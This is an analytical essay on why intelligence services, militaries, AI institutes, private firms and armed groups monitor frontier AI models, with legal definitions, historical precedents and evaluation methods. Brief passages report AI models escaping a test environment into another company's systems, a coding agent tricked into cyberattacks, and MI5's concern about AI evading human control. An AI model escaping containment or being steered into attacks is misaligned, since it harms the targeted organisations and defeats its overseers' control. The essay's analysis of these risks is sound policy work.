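# Why Military, Intelligence and Non-State Security Organisations Monitor Frontier AI Models

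## Frontier models and the organisations that watch them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them. Intelligence services, armed forces, government testing offices, private intelligence firms, research institutes and criminal groups monitor these models, and some learn what a model can do before the public can use it. Most of these organisations are security actors, meaning that their work is to protect against, prepare for or use force, espionage or cyberattack. A non-state security organisation is a security actor that is not part of a government, whatever its clients, funding or aims. Several familiar kinds of organisation are hard to classify under this definition.

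### What makes a model a frontier model

A definition by rank changes whenever the models improve, so official bodies have looked for something firmer. NCSC NZ's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, a notice from New Zealand's government cyber-security agency, defines frontier AI by ability, as the latest models, which excel at advanced reasoning and at carrying out tasks on their own. California's statute SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses a numerical threshold instead. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting the original training run and any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer adds later.

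The computing threshold is convenient because a developer knows before training starts whether the law will apply. But computing power is only an indirect measure of a model's ability. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities, might bring a model close to the frontier with less computing power than the threshold. The legislature seems to have expected such problems. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions, and it must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model falls under them.

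The most valuable thing a watcher could obtain is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model itself, and the developer can no longer close their account or log their queries. Distillation, which trains another model on the original's outputs, produces only an imitation. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the Chinese Communist Party could rapidly adapt stolen American models to its own ends.

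### What outsiders can see at each stage

An outsider's view of a model is fairly good at first, then worsens before it improves. Training needs a great many chips, and the data centres that house them need land, permits and electricity, so analysts can find the sites in satellite images and planning files. This is open-source intelligence, which is drawn from lawfully available material such as images, permits, papers and job advertisements. It gives a rough idea of how much computing power a company will have, but rarely shows which model the company will train at a site.

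Once training begins, the evidence about a frontier model is held by its developer. The model is called an emerging model from the planning of its training until its wide release, and few outsiders know what it can do during that time. Even governments see little. CSET calls frontier development "relatively opaque" to the US government, unlike earlier technologies that the government funded and helped to develop.

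A developer's staff may use a finished model before anyone outside the company has access to it. Under California's SB 53, a large developer (one with over $500 million in yearly revenue) must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, by default every three months. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

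In a restricted release, the developer gives selected outsiders access to a model, some as customers and some as testers. Under SB 53, making a model available to a third party for use counts as deployment, even if there is only one customer, and the developer must publish a report. Providing access mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a testing office can spend weeks with a model before the law requires the developer to publish anything about it. The Standard's *Microsoft, xAI and Google will share AI models with US gov't* reports that by May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Department of Commerce's office for testing AI models, had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that the public could not yet use.

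A model's visibility increases most at public release. Anyone can then query it, and the SB 53 report must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. A careful reader will treat the report as the developer's own account.

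Others can start copying a model as soon as it answers queries. In September 2026 three American agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of distilling US models since 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies put the amount taken at billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year. These accusations come from one government and from competitors of the accused. Axios also reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claims distillers can release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of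 the cost. The word "appear" matters because a copy may do well on familiar tests and worse elsewhere.

At this stage the developer can see more than an outsider, because its logs contain the suspicious queries, while an outsider sees only a rival product that resembles an older one. Covert theft of weights may leave no public trace. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to weights is in itself a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

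### Monitoring, testing, espionage and control

Monitoring means collecting information repeatedly in order to notice change. For example, an organisation might read each safety report a company publishes about its models and compare it with the last one. Reading a single report would just be research. The company meant the reports for the public, so the organisation needs nobody's consent to read them, but it learns only what the company decided to publish.

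The organisation then opens an ordinary account and tests the public model with a few thousand questions, producing evidence of its own. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the large AI companies, uses the term "frontier capability assessment" for a procedure meant to determine whether a model could increase risks to public safety and security, for instance by helping someone develop a biological weapon. An organisation that runs such tests on one model after another is doing capability tracking, which means estimating over time what models can do, from tests, use or indirect signs. The developer might also give it privileged access, which is permission to test or use a model, or see its developer's records, beyond what the public gets. For example, it might be allowed to test an unreleased version or read internal records.

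If the organisation bribes one of the developer's employees because it does not want to wait for the next model, that is espionage. *How Spies Operate*, a public explainer from MI5, Britain's domestic security service, describes an agent as someone who secretly provides information to an intelligence officer. The employee fits that description if the organisation is a foreign intelligence service. If it is a private firm, a prosecutor would more likely speak of stolen trade secrets, though the method is the same. The developer calls this problem insider risk, the danger that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or alters what they can reach. If the organisation also follows engineers home or reads their messages, it is engaged in surveillance of developers, which means monitoring the people who build a model, their offices and their communications.

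Espionage differs from monitoring in that the organisation gets the information secretly and against the will of the company that holds it. The information itself may be the same. For example, an employee may hand over exactly the test score that the company will publish in next month's safety report.

Intelligence services have traditionally valued secret sources above open ones. Engelsberg Ideas' *The Spy and the State* treats open sources as complementary to the core business of covertly obtaining secrets, and MI5's *Gathering Intelligence* describes public information as useful mainly for background. This ranking may not hold for publicly released AI models, because a competent tester with an account can probably learn more about a model's abilities than an informant could reveal. Before release, secret sources still seem more valuable.

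Finally, the organisation vetoes the release. Unlike the earlier steps, this is control, because it changes what happens to the model. The power to veto may rest on a statute, a contract, ownership of the company or a credible threat, and none of the earlier steps provides it. Under the agreements that The Standard describes, CAISI may evaluate models before deployment and do research on them. This gives it considerable knowledge of the models, but those terms alone don't give it the right to block a release.

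Verification and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) are two further ideas that connect monitoring to control. Verification means checking that a party keeps an agreement. MAIM is the proposal that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Both would need good monitoring, but only verification needs the consent of the party being monitored.

### Watchers that belong to states

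Several signals intelligence agencies, including the NSA, both intercept communications and defend their government's networks. U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* reports that General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, gave preventing malicious foreign actors from stealing American AI capabilities as one reason for the new centre. The agency now calls it the Super Intelligence Security Center. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes its task as protecting training data, models and their abilities from attack, theft and damage, in partnership with industry and academia. This declared interest is defensive, but an agency that collects foreign signals presumably also wants to know about foreign models, and it has good reason to keep that interest secret.

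Counterintelligence services look for spies, and Britain's, MI5, also looks for terrorists. It set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre in 2026. According to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, the centre works with the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. MI5 is also interested in the models themselves, and its 2025 threat update, as quoted by the House of Lords Library, names autonomous AI systems that may evade human control as a potential future risk.

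Military bodies monitor frontier models partly by buying and using them. In May 2026 the Pentagon said it had agreements with seven AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. An army that uses a model every day learns things about it that published scores don't show. Research agencies look further ahead. CSET proposes that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and its counterpart in the intelligence community study how to disrupt rogue AI agents and how an adversary might sabotage American AI development.

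Government AI institutes, such as CAISI in the US and the AI Security Institute in Britain, exist to test models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI has agreements with five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI), and that the new ones allow testing in classified environments. This matters because some of the best test questions are secret. CSET describes evaluations in which CAISI and the national laboratories use classified datasets to judge chemical and biological risks, while the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.

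### Watchers outside the state

Private intelligence firms collect information and sell it to companies and governments. Strider, an American firm, sells warnings about state-sponsored espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes its chief executive as saying that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. He may be right, but his firm also makes its money from customers who believe this.

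Corporate threat-intelligence teams monitor frontier models for their own companies. Microsoft, for example, works with OpenAI to track attack activity. These teams can read logs that a foreign intelligence service would have to steal. They look mostly at users, and they learn a good deal about what the model can do from what users attempt.

Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models with the developer's permission, while arms-control and policy institutes mostly work from the public record. The Federation of American Scientists, long known for its estimates of nuclear arsenals, has moved into this field. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs out of faith in institutions.

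Industry bodies pool what their members already know. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what it covers: flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them; and "capabilities of concern", such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. A year later, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards), under confidentiality and competition-law rules. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much members share. The Forum plans to bring in other frontier companies first and to build channels to governments as needed. Developers can already choose to brief an agency informally on a new capability, as the Forum noted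 in May 2026.

Bodies of this type also exist well outside the AI industry. WaterISAC circulates security warnings among water utilities. Two days after the three agencies accused the Chinese companies, it passed the warning on to its members in its *Joint Advisory* (2026).

There is little public evidence that private military companies monitor frontier models. Their interest is an inference from their business, since they sell armed services and have an obvious use for models that plan operations or guide drones. There is more evidence about armed and criminal groups. MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said in October 2026 that the service had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. These groups are unlikely to read many safety reports. They monitor models by trying them out, and would be more interested in failed safeguards than in benchmark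 scores.

The table sets out the typical case for each kind of watcher.

| Watcher | Client | Aim | Legal powers | Access to models | Accountable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals intelligence | Government, armed forces | Foreign secrets; defence of state systems | Interception under statute | Intercepts; partnerships with developers | Ministers, legislators, courts |
| Counterintelligence | Government | Stopping spies and, in some countries, terrorists | Surveillance under warrant | Secret sources; partner agencies | In Britain, the Home Secretary and a parliamentary committee |
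| Military research | Armed forces | Using AI in war and countering an enemy's use | Procurement; classification | Models on classified networks, by contract | Defence ministry, legislature |
| Government AI institute | Government | Measuring abilities and risks | Few; works by agreement | Unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards | Parent ministry |
| Private intelligence firm | Whoever pays | Selling warning or advantage | Those of any company | Public material, bought data, human sources | Clients, courts |
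| Corporate threat-intelligence team | Its own company | Finding attacks and misuse | Terms of service; closing accounts | Internal logs, sometimes unreleased models | Management |
| Independent evaluator | Developers, donors, governments | Establishing what a model can do | None | Privileged access, by permission | Funders; terms of access |
| Arms-control or policy institute | Donors, policymakers | Informing rules and treaties | None | Mostly public material | Board, donors, readers |
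| Industry information-sharing body | Member firms | Pooling warnings | Those in the members' agreement | What members choose to share | Members; competition authorities |
| Private military company | Governments, companies | Selling armed services | Contract; licence where a state requires one | Public or purchased models | Clients; patchy licensing |
| Armed or criminal group | Itself, sometimes a paying state | Attack, profit, propaganda | None | Public, copied or stolen models | Its own leaders |

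Legal power and access to models are only loosely connected. An independent evaluator with no more authority than a private citizen may get two weeks of access to an unreleased model, while a counterintelligence service that can use warrants may have to wait for a developer to invite it.

### Hard cases for the word "non-state"

A company that earns all its income from a defence ministry is non-state under the definition, because its staff answer to its owners and it can't issue a warrant. This classification is right for questions about legal powers, but it can mislead readers about who ends up with the information, since whatever the company finds out goes to the ministry.

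The relationship is less clear when no contract exists. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* reports that McCallum described Russian services "scrambling to pay criminals to do their bidding". Payment doesn't make the criminals state employees, but international law can attribute an act to a state when the state instructs, directs or controls the person who commits it. The American agencies say that the six Chinese companies distilled US models, likely with their government's awareness. Even if that is true, the companies would still count as non-state actors, because awareness alone is not enough for attribution.

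A laboratory's security team is non-state even if it consists largely of former intelligence officers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have hired such people, and Nakasone sits on OpenAI's board. Former officers gave up their official powers when they left government but kept their experience and contacts. These may greatly affect how information travels, but they do not put the team under a minister's orders. An officer on secondment counts as state, because the officer will return to the service and can still receive instructions from it.

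State funding does little to settle whether a research institute is a state body. A university centre that depends on government grants is non-state because it chooses its own conclusions. CAISI is a state body because it is part of a ministry, although CSET lists it beside METR and Apollo Research as a "third-party" evaluation organisation. Both labels are correct, since a third party is anyone other than the developer and its customer, including a government office. The American national laboratories are harder to classify. The Department of Energy owns most of them, but contractors employ the staff. Since the department sets their mission and controls the secrets they work with, their tests of weapons risks are best regarded as state work.

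An intergovernmental alliance such as NATO should count as a state organisation, because its members are governments and they decide by consensus. Read literally, the definition would class NATO as non-state, alongside METR and al-Qaeda, because it is not part of any one government. Classifying organisations by who gives the orders would fix this. For monitoring, NATO differs from a national agency because it relies heavily on the intelligence its members choose to share, and a member that learns about a frontier model early may prefer to keep that knowledge to itself.

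## Why a security organisation would watch a new model

Watching frontier models takes skilled staff, and an organisation that pays for them gives up something else. The case for paying rests on four premises:

1. The model could change what the organisation or its adversaries can do.
2. The change may come with little public notice.
3. Watching buys usable time or advantage at an acceptable cost.
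4. Nobody else already supplies the information.

An organisation should monitor new models if all four premises are true for it. The premises about change, notice and time could be true for almost everyone, but a small organisation might still do better to leave the monitoring to a government agency and read what it publishes. Whether a non-state organisation has its own reason to monitor therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise.

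### Seven motives

Which discoveries are useful depends on what the organisation wants. One that wants early warning tries to learn what is coming before it has to make a decision. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), Fist, who works on technology policy at the non-profit Institute for Progress, asked Congress for a government team able to predict the abilities of unreleased models from research papers, code and indirect signs. The decision may have nothing to do with an attack. Fist wanted the team to advise on the technical limits in export controls, among other things.

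Defending one's own systems is a narrower motive. The best evidence for it is a warning from the cyber-security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), dated 22 June, six senior officials predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They reasoned that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its first use in an attack. They therefore told company boards to install security updates faster, deal with software its makers no longer support, cut unnecessary connections and rehearse for breaches. They also urged defenders to use AI themselves.

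The officials did not spell out what would happen within months. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took them to mean that the public would soon have hacking abilities that already existed in models AI companies were trying to withhold. Regan's CNN report, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, took them to mean that models able to overwhelm government and business defences were still months away. Either way, the agencies were following the models to tell defenders how fast to work.

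Some security organisations monitor new models to protect the developers. For example, the NSA and two other agencies published a warning about Chinese distillation on 8 September 2026. Organisations with this motive mainly watch thieves and imitators, and need to understand the model only well enough to judge what they would gain from it.

An organisation that wants a model for its own use asks what the model does, what it costs and whether it will remain available. Availability became an urgent concern in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and government users in allied countries lost access without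 warning. A foreign government that depends on an American model therefore has reason to watch the US government as well as the developer.

Private firms watch because they can sell what they find. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project published a report listing the addresses, computing capacity and main stakeholders of 207 AI data centres in China. They addressed it partly to businesses, so it was presumably also a good advertisement for Strider's paid services.

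Others want to restrain the powerful by telling the public what governments would rather leave vague. In 2025 Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher, and his team used satellite images to estimate the damage to Iran's nuclear facilities during the conflict with Israel. Their findings contradicted some of the Trump administration's statements, according to Fillmore's report for Lewis's own institute. Nobody has yet done anything so direct with a frontier model, but the same motive is a reason to monitor one.

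The newest motive is to detect models that act outside human control. McCallum, the head of MI5, raised this risk in his annual threat update speech on 16 October 2025 (Reuters, *UK facing growing threat from Russia, Iran, and terrorists, MI5 chief says*, 2025). In *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, he said that the service needed to "scope out" such systems while it dealt with present threats. He added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and was on the whole a tech optimist, but he thought it reckless to ignore the potential for harm.

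McCallum's speech is good evidence that MI5 takes the possibility seriously. It is weaker evidence of what MI5 does, because he described no monitoring programme. The Independent (2025) did report, however, that British spies had begun work on the problem. Nine months later, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski attributed this to poor containment rather than to any intention of the models.

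An organisation can have several of these motives, and they can conflict. A signals intelligence agency that learns of a model good at finding software flaws could warn the software's owners, or keep quiet and use the flaws against a foreign government. A firm that sells warnings loses revenue when it gives them away.

### Whether the model changes what anyone can do

The best-documented change so far is in cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded. They also cite tests that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026. In those tests, the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as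 many steps of a simulated attack on a company as the best model from eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65.

No public model finished that attack. In July, British and American government testers reported another simulation, in which the strongest models reached the end in six or seven out of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them.

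One could object that simulated attacks reveal little about real damage. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves emphasise that attackers in the campaigns so far got in through unpatched software, default passwords and exposed services, and that AI does not yet create a way into a well-maintained network. Fixing these faults would leave an organisation fairly safe whichever model was newest, and would help it more than reading about models.

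Organisations that want to use a model face a similar difficulty, since they don't automatically gain its abilities. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), draws on interviews with senior national security figures, including Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. Danzig thought AI's effect on armed forces would depend mostly on how well they absorbed it, and he compared a force that could not do so to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

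The objection is right about priorities, but no large organisation fixes everything, and how quickly it should fix a new flaw depends on how long attackers take to use it. If that time falls from a month to a day, an organisation that installs updates once a month goes from reasonably prompt to exposed for most of the month. It needs to know that this has happened, even if it can ignore nearly everything else about the model. Most organisations therefore have reason to monitor new models, but for a much smaller set of facts than enthusiasts for monitoring might suppose.

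### Whether the change comes without notice

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and DeepSeek claimed that R1 beat OpenAI's comparable model on several tests. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article, says that senior policymakers from the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, as did many leading American developers.

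According to The Washington Times, Katrina Mulligan, who handled OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials, told a conference that the company had briefed senior officials before it released its first reasoning model. OpenAI told them it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek appeared five months later, so the estimate was about right, but OpenAI had not expected that a Chinese laboratory would be the first to catch up. Fist thinks people exaggerated the size of the event. He puts DeepSeek's most impressive advances about eight months behind the best American models and calls the popular comparison with Sputnik misleading.

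Analysts could have learned about DeepSeek from public sources. The company had published its research, Chinese media had run detailed profiles of it since 2023, and SemiAnalysis, a private research firm, had written several times about its abilities. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used its chatbot as early as autumn 2024. The agencies keep what they knew secret, so outsiders can't tell whether analysts missed the company or wrote about it and nobody important read their reports.

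But an official who hasn't read a published paper gets no warning from it. Fist complains that Washington's first reaction relied on DeepSeek's own analysis of its models because the government had no independent analysis. The episode supports the premise if "little public notice" means little notice to those who are not looking. On that reading, it is a reason to employ more people to read Chinese papers and test models on the day of release, but no special reason for espionage, since the missing information was not secret.

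Some evidence suggests that agencies continued to underestimate foreign developers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which draws on conversations with officials in June 2026, reports that China and Japan had come closer to the American frontier, and faster, than intelligence agencies expected. The officials are unnamed, and agencies could use their surprise to argue for larger budgets.

### Whether watching buys usable time

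A warning is useful only if its recipient can act on it before the event. Suppose criminals can use a new model to exploit a flaw in a hospital scanner eight weeks after the model's release, but the scanner's manufacturer needs twelve weeks to supply an update. A warning on the day of release wouldn't give the manufacturer enough time, but it would give hospitals plenty of time to disconnect the scanner from the internet. A hospital that can't run the scanner offline would gain almost nothing from the warning.

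Watching a new model is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *qF* + *C*, where *p* is the chance that watching produces a correct warning in time, *L* is the loss that warning would prevent, *q* is the chance of a false alarm, *F* is the loss from acting on it, and *C* is the cost of watching. Nobody can estimate these values precisely for frontier models, but the inequality shows which quantities people disagree about.

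AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues, in effect, that monitoring is unlikely to detect real advances and likely to raise false alarms. Watchers tend to count chips and data centres, but DeepSeek's developers credited much of R1's success to better algorithms, which satellite images don't show. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and it takes place in many laboratories at once. A government that saw a rival stockpile chips might conclude that the rival was racing ahead when it was only preparing a national cloud-computing service.

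Data centres may also become a worse guide, because developers could spread the training of one model over several smaller sites. Clark, in *Import AI 398*, describes a Google DeepMind method that makes this easier by cutting the communication needed between computers in different places by a factor of about a hundred. Clark reports real training runs only for models of up to 4 billion weights. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, or 700 times as many, so success in those runs doesn't show whether the method works at the frontier.

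These problems are serious for the state the essay has in mind, which must decide whether to sabotage a rival's AI project under a scheme such as MAIM. For that state, *F* could include a war. Most watchers are considering much smaller steps. A hospital that installs an update early because of a false alarm wastes a weekend, but many wasted weekends are worthwhile if one correct warning keeps its operating theatres open. Poor information can therefore justify minor precautions, but this evidence suggests that watchers lack the quality of information needed for drastic responses.

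### Whether somebody else already supplies the information

By 2026, a great deal of information about frontier models was free. Developers published safety reports, government institutes published some of their tests, and agencies issued public warnings. CyberScoop points out that the Five Eyes officials cited no secret sources in June and that much of their reasoning matched what public experts had said for months. If several of the world's best-equipped intelligence agencies reach conclusions close to the public consensus, a charity with three analysts is unlikely to improve on it, and might as well rely on news coverage and spend its money on something else.

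This objection is the strongest, and for many organisations it is correct. It fails where existing suppliers leave a gap they are unwilling or unable to fill. Some information stays secret because that benefits a government or developer, and some is public but too general. CyberScoop observes that the agencies' advice has changed little in decades. The advice may still be right, but a hospital deciding which machines to disconnect first will need something more specific.

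Even then, a gap is a reason to watch only if the organisation can fill it. Pruet and colleagues argue that security planners depend on better information from the AI laboratories, much as Cold War planners depended on nuclear scientists. They work for an AI laboratory themselves, but the point is plausible, at least for unreleased models.

Distrust is a more durable reason to watch than secrecy. If every developer and government published everything it knew, an organisation concerned only about secrecy could stop watching, but one that exists to check their claims would have to continue, because even a full account would come from a party with a stake in the matter. Such an organisation deliberately duplicates some of their work in order to check it.

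### Nuclear and chemical precedents

During the Second World War the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, sent its Alsos mission across Europe with the advancing armies to find out how close Germany was to having a bomb of its own. *Alsos Mission* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014) recounts that the mission captured most of the key German scientists, stores of uranium ore and thousands of research documents. *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal* (U.S. Army) quotes the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, who wrote that documents in Strasbourg proved in November 1944 that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind in reactor research.

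Alsos succeeded as an intelligence mission, but its findings changed little. British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1944 that the Allies could not accept this as final while other explanations remained possible. The Americans also kept building the bomb after the Strasbourg findings. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that better monitoring would calm a race between AI developers. The success against Germany also did not carry over to the Soviet Union, which, Houghton notes, had its first bomb almost four years earlier than American experts expected.

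The comparison with AI does not hold for access. Goudsmit attributed the mission's success to reaching strategic places before the evidence could disappear, and it could reach them because an army had just conquered them. No one can search a rival's AI company this way in peacetime. However, anyone can test a model once its developer has released it, which was not possible with a German bomb in 1944.

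The disclosure of Iran's nuclear site at Natanz more closely resembles a non-state watcher's situation. On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group, held a press conference in Washington about secret sites at Natanz and Arak. In its *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002), the group takes credit for revealing both. The story is often told as one of exiles finding what governments had missed.

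Lewis disputes this in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). He relies on the journalist Mark Hibbs, who reported that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz since roughly the end of 2001. In mid-2002 the United States gave the site's coordinates to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Lewis thinks that someone then leaked the information to the opposition group. His account depends partly on unnamed officials, and he concedes that no one can be certain until the relevant information is declassified. There is less doubt that the group misidentified Natanz as a plant for producing nuclear fuel, a mistake Lewis describes again in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (2007).

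On 12 December 2002 a private institute, the Institute for Science and International Security, publicly corrected the mistake. *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2002) presented satellite images of both sites. The institute judged from the buildings and other sources that Natanz was unlikely to make fuel and was most likely a gas centrifuge plant, which enriches uranium. The Arms Control Association noted that inspectors were already planning a visit, so they didn't learn of the site from this report, but the public learned what kind of plant it probably was. The institute kept watching, and the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite Photo Shows Activity at Iran Nuclear Plant* describes an image from January 2006 with seven new buildings under construction.

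A government knew more than the institute did but had not told the public, so the institute had its own reason to watch. The opposition group had a reason too, but it was also an enemy of the Iranian government, and its account located the plant correctly but described it wrongly. The analogy with AI fails in what a photograph can show. An analyst can tell something about a centrifuge plant from the shape of its buildings, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

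Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, studied weapons technology because it wanted to use it. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) puts the toll at thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured. The sect also tried and failed to make biological weapons (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on insiders' accounts to study the sect's difficulties. Danzig explains the difference between the chemical and biological work in *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (CNAS, 2011), saying that a trained person can follow a chemical recipe, but growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". Such a group therefore needs to know whether its own members can make a technology work.

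The Aum case doesn't apply directly to AI, because Aum had to make its weapons itself, while a group that wants to use a model needs only an account or a downloaded copy. A model might also supply some of the expertise that Aum's biologists lacked, though its advice can't replace laboratory practice. NTI also stresses how few such cases exist, so Aum can illustrate a motive without showing how common it is.

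### Four organisations and what each would watch

A body through which hospitals share warnings about cyberattacks, as water utilities do through WaterISAC, would look for signs that models can exploit flaws in the ageing software that runs scanners and patient records, and that criminals have begun to use such models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that by 2028 attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology, at scale and across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Regan quotes Olivia Shen, a security researcher at the University of Sydney, who expects small and medium-sized businesses to be more exposed than large ones. Small clinics are probably also more exposed than large hospitals.

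Government agencies already give the hospital body most of the general warnings, but they don't know which machines its members own. The hospital body does, which gives it a narrow reason of its own to watch new models, and it doesn't need to count China's chips to do so. It should probably spend most of its money on turning public findings into a list of machines to update or disconnect, and commission its own tests only for those machines.

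A private intelligence firm depends more than anyone on the premise that nobody else supplies the information, since clients won't pay for what they can read for free. It would therefore track facts that are tedious or difficult to find, such as who owns a data centre, which of its partners have military ties and which engineers have changed employers. It may have little interest in the model itself. The firm can prosper even if the model changes nothing, as long as clients believe otherwise, which gives it a reason to emphasise alarming findings and say little about dull ones.

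A disarmament charity has few secrets worth stealing and nothing to sell. It would follow military contracts, governments' claims about their models, and their promises to keep people in charge of weapons. It might study a new clause in a defence contract but would have no interest in a model's improvement at medicine, however large. It hopes that monitoring will give it a few weeks to act before a treaty conference or a vote in parliament. Its case on the fourth premise is strong, because defence ministries rarely publish evidence against their own policies, and someone outside the ministry would have to check even a full report. However, it can't test a model on a classified network, and it could lose the credibility on which its influence depends by making one false accusation.

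An armed group would look for failed safeguards, and for models with public weights that run on a computer its members can buy. It also has reason to follow the models its pursuers use. McCallum said MI5 uses AI to pick out the one image that contains a gun, and to find a phrase in suspects' messages that reveals an assassination plot.

Yet most armed groups probably have little reason to monitor models systematically. Other people already look for failed safeguards and discuss them openly, and every experiment on a commercial model leaves a record in the developer's logs. Waiting for others to find out what works is easier and safer. A counterterrorism analyst looking for such a group's monitoring effort might find only a few clumsy attempts to get help from a chatbot.

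## Estimating what a model can do

A hospital body deciding which machines to disconnect and an armed group looking for failed safeguards both need to know what a new model can do. Nobody can yet determine this from the model's weights, so testers infer it from the model's behaviour. They choose tasks, run the model on them with a particular set of tools and budget, score the results, and use the score to judge what threat the model poses in the real world. Every step can go wrong, but the last is the hardest to check because it involves no measurement.

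### From a task to a threat

Testers prefer tasks that a computer can mark. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear criterion of success, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Most jobs lack such a clear criterion, and METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

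A model's score can depend as much on its tools and the number of tokens it may use as on the tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) allows models only 2.5 million tokens on each of its short hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that this limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. On longer simulated attacks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and scores are still rising when the tokens run out.

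Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, under the standard setup and 99.9 per cent under one that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. The lower score is the right one for comparing companies' models, but a defender should care more about the higher score because an attacker will use whichever setup works best.

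A scoring program that checks only the final answer can't distinguish an answer the model worked out from one it found ready-made. Luck also affects scores when testers can run only a few attempts.

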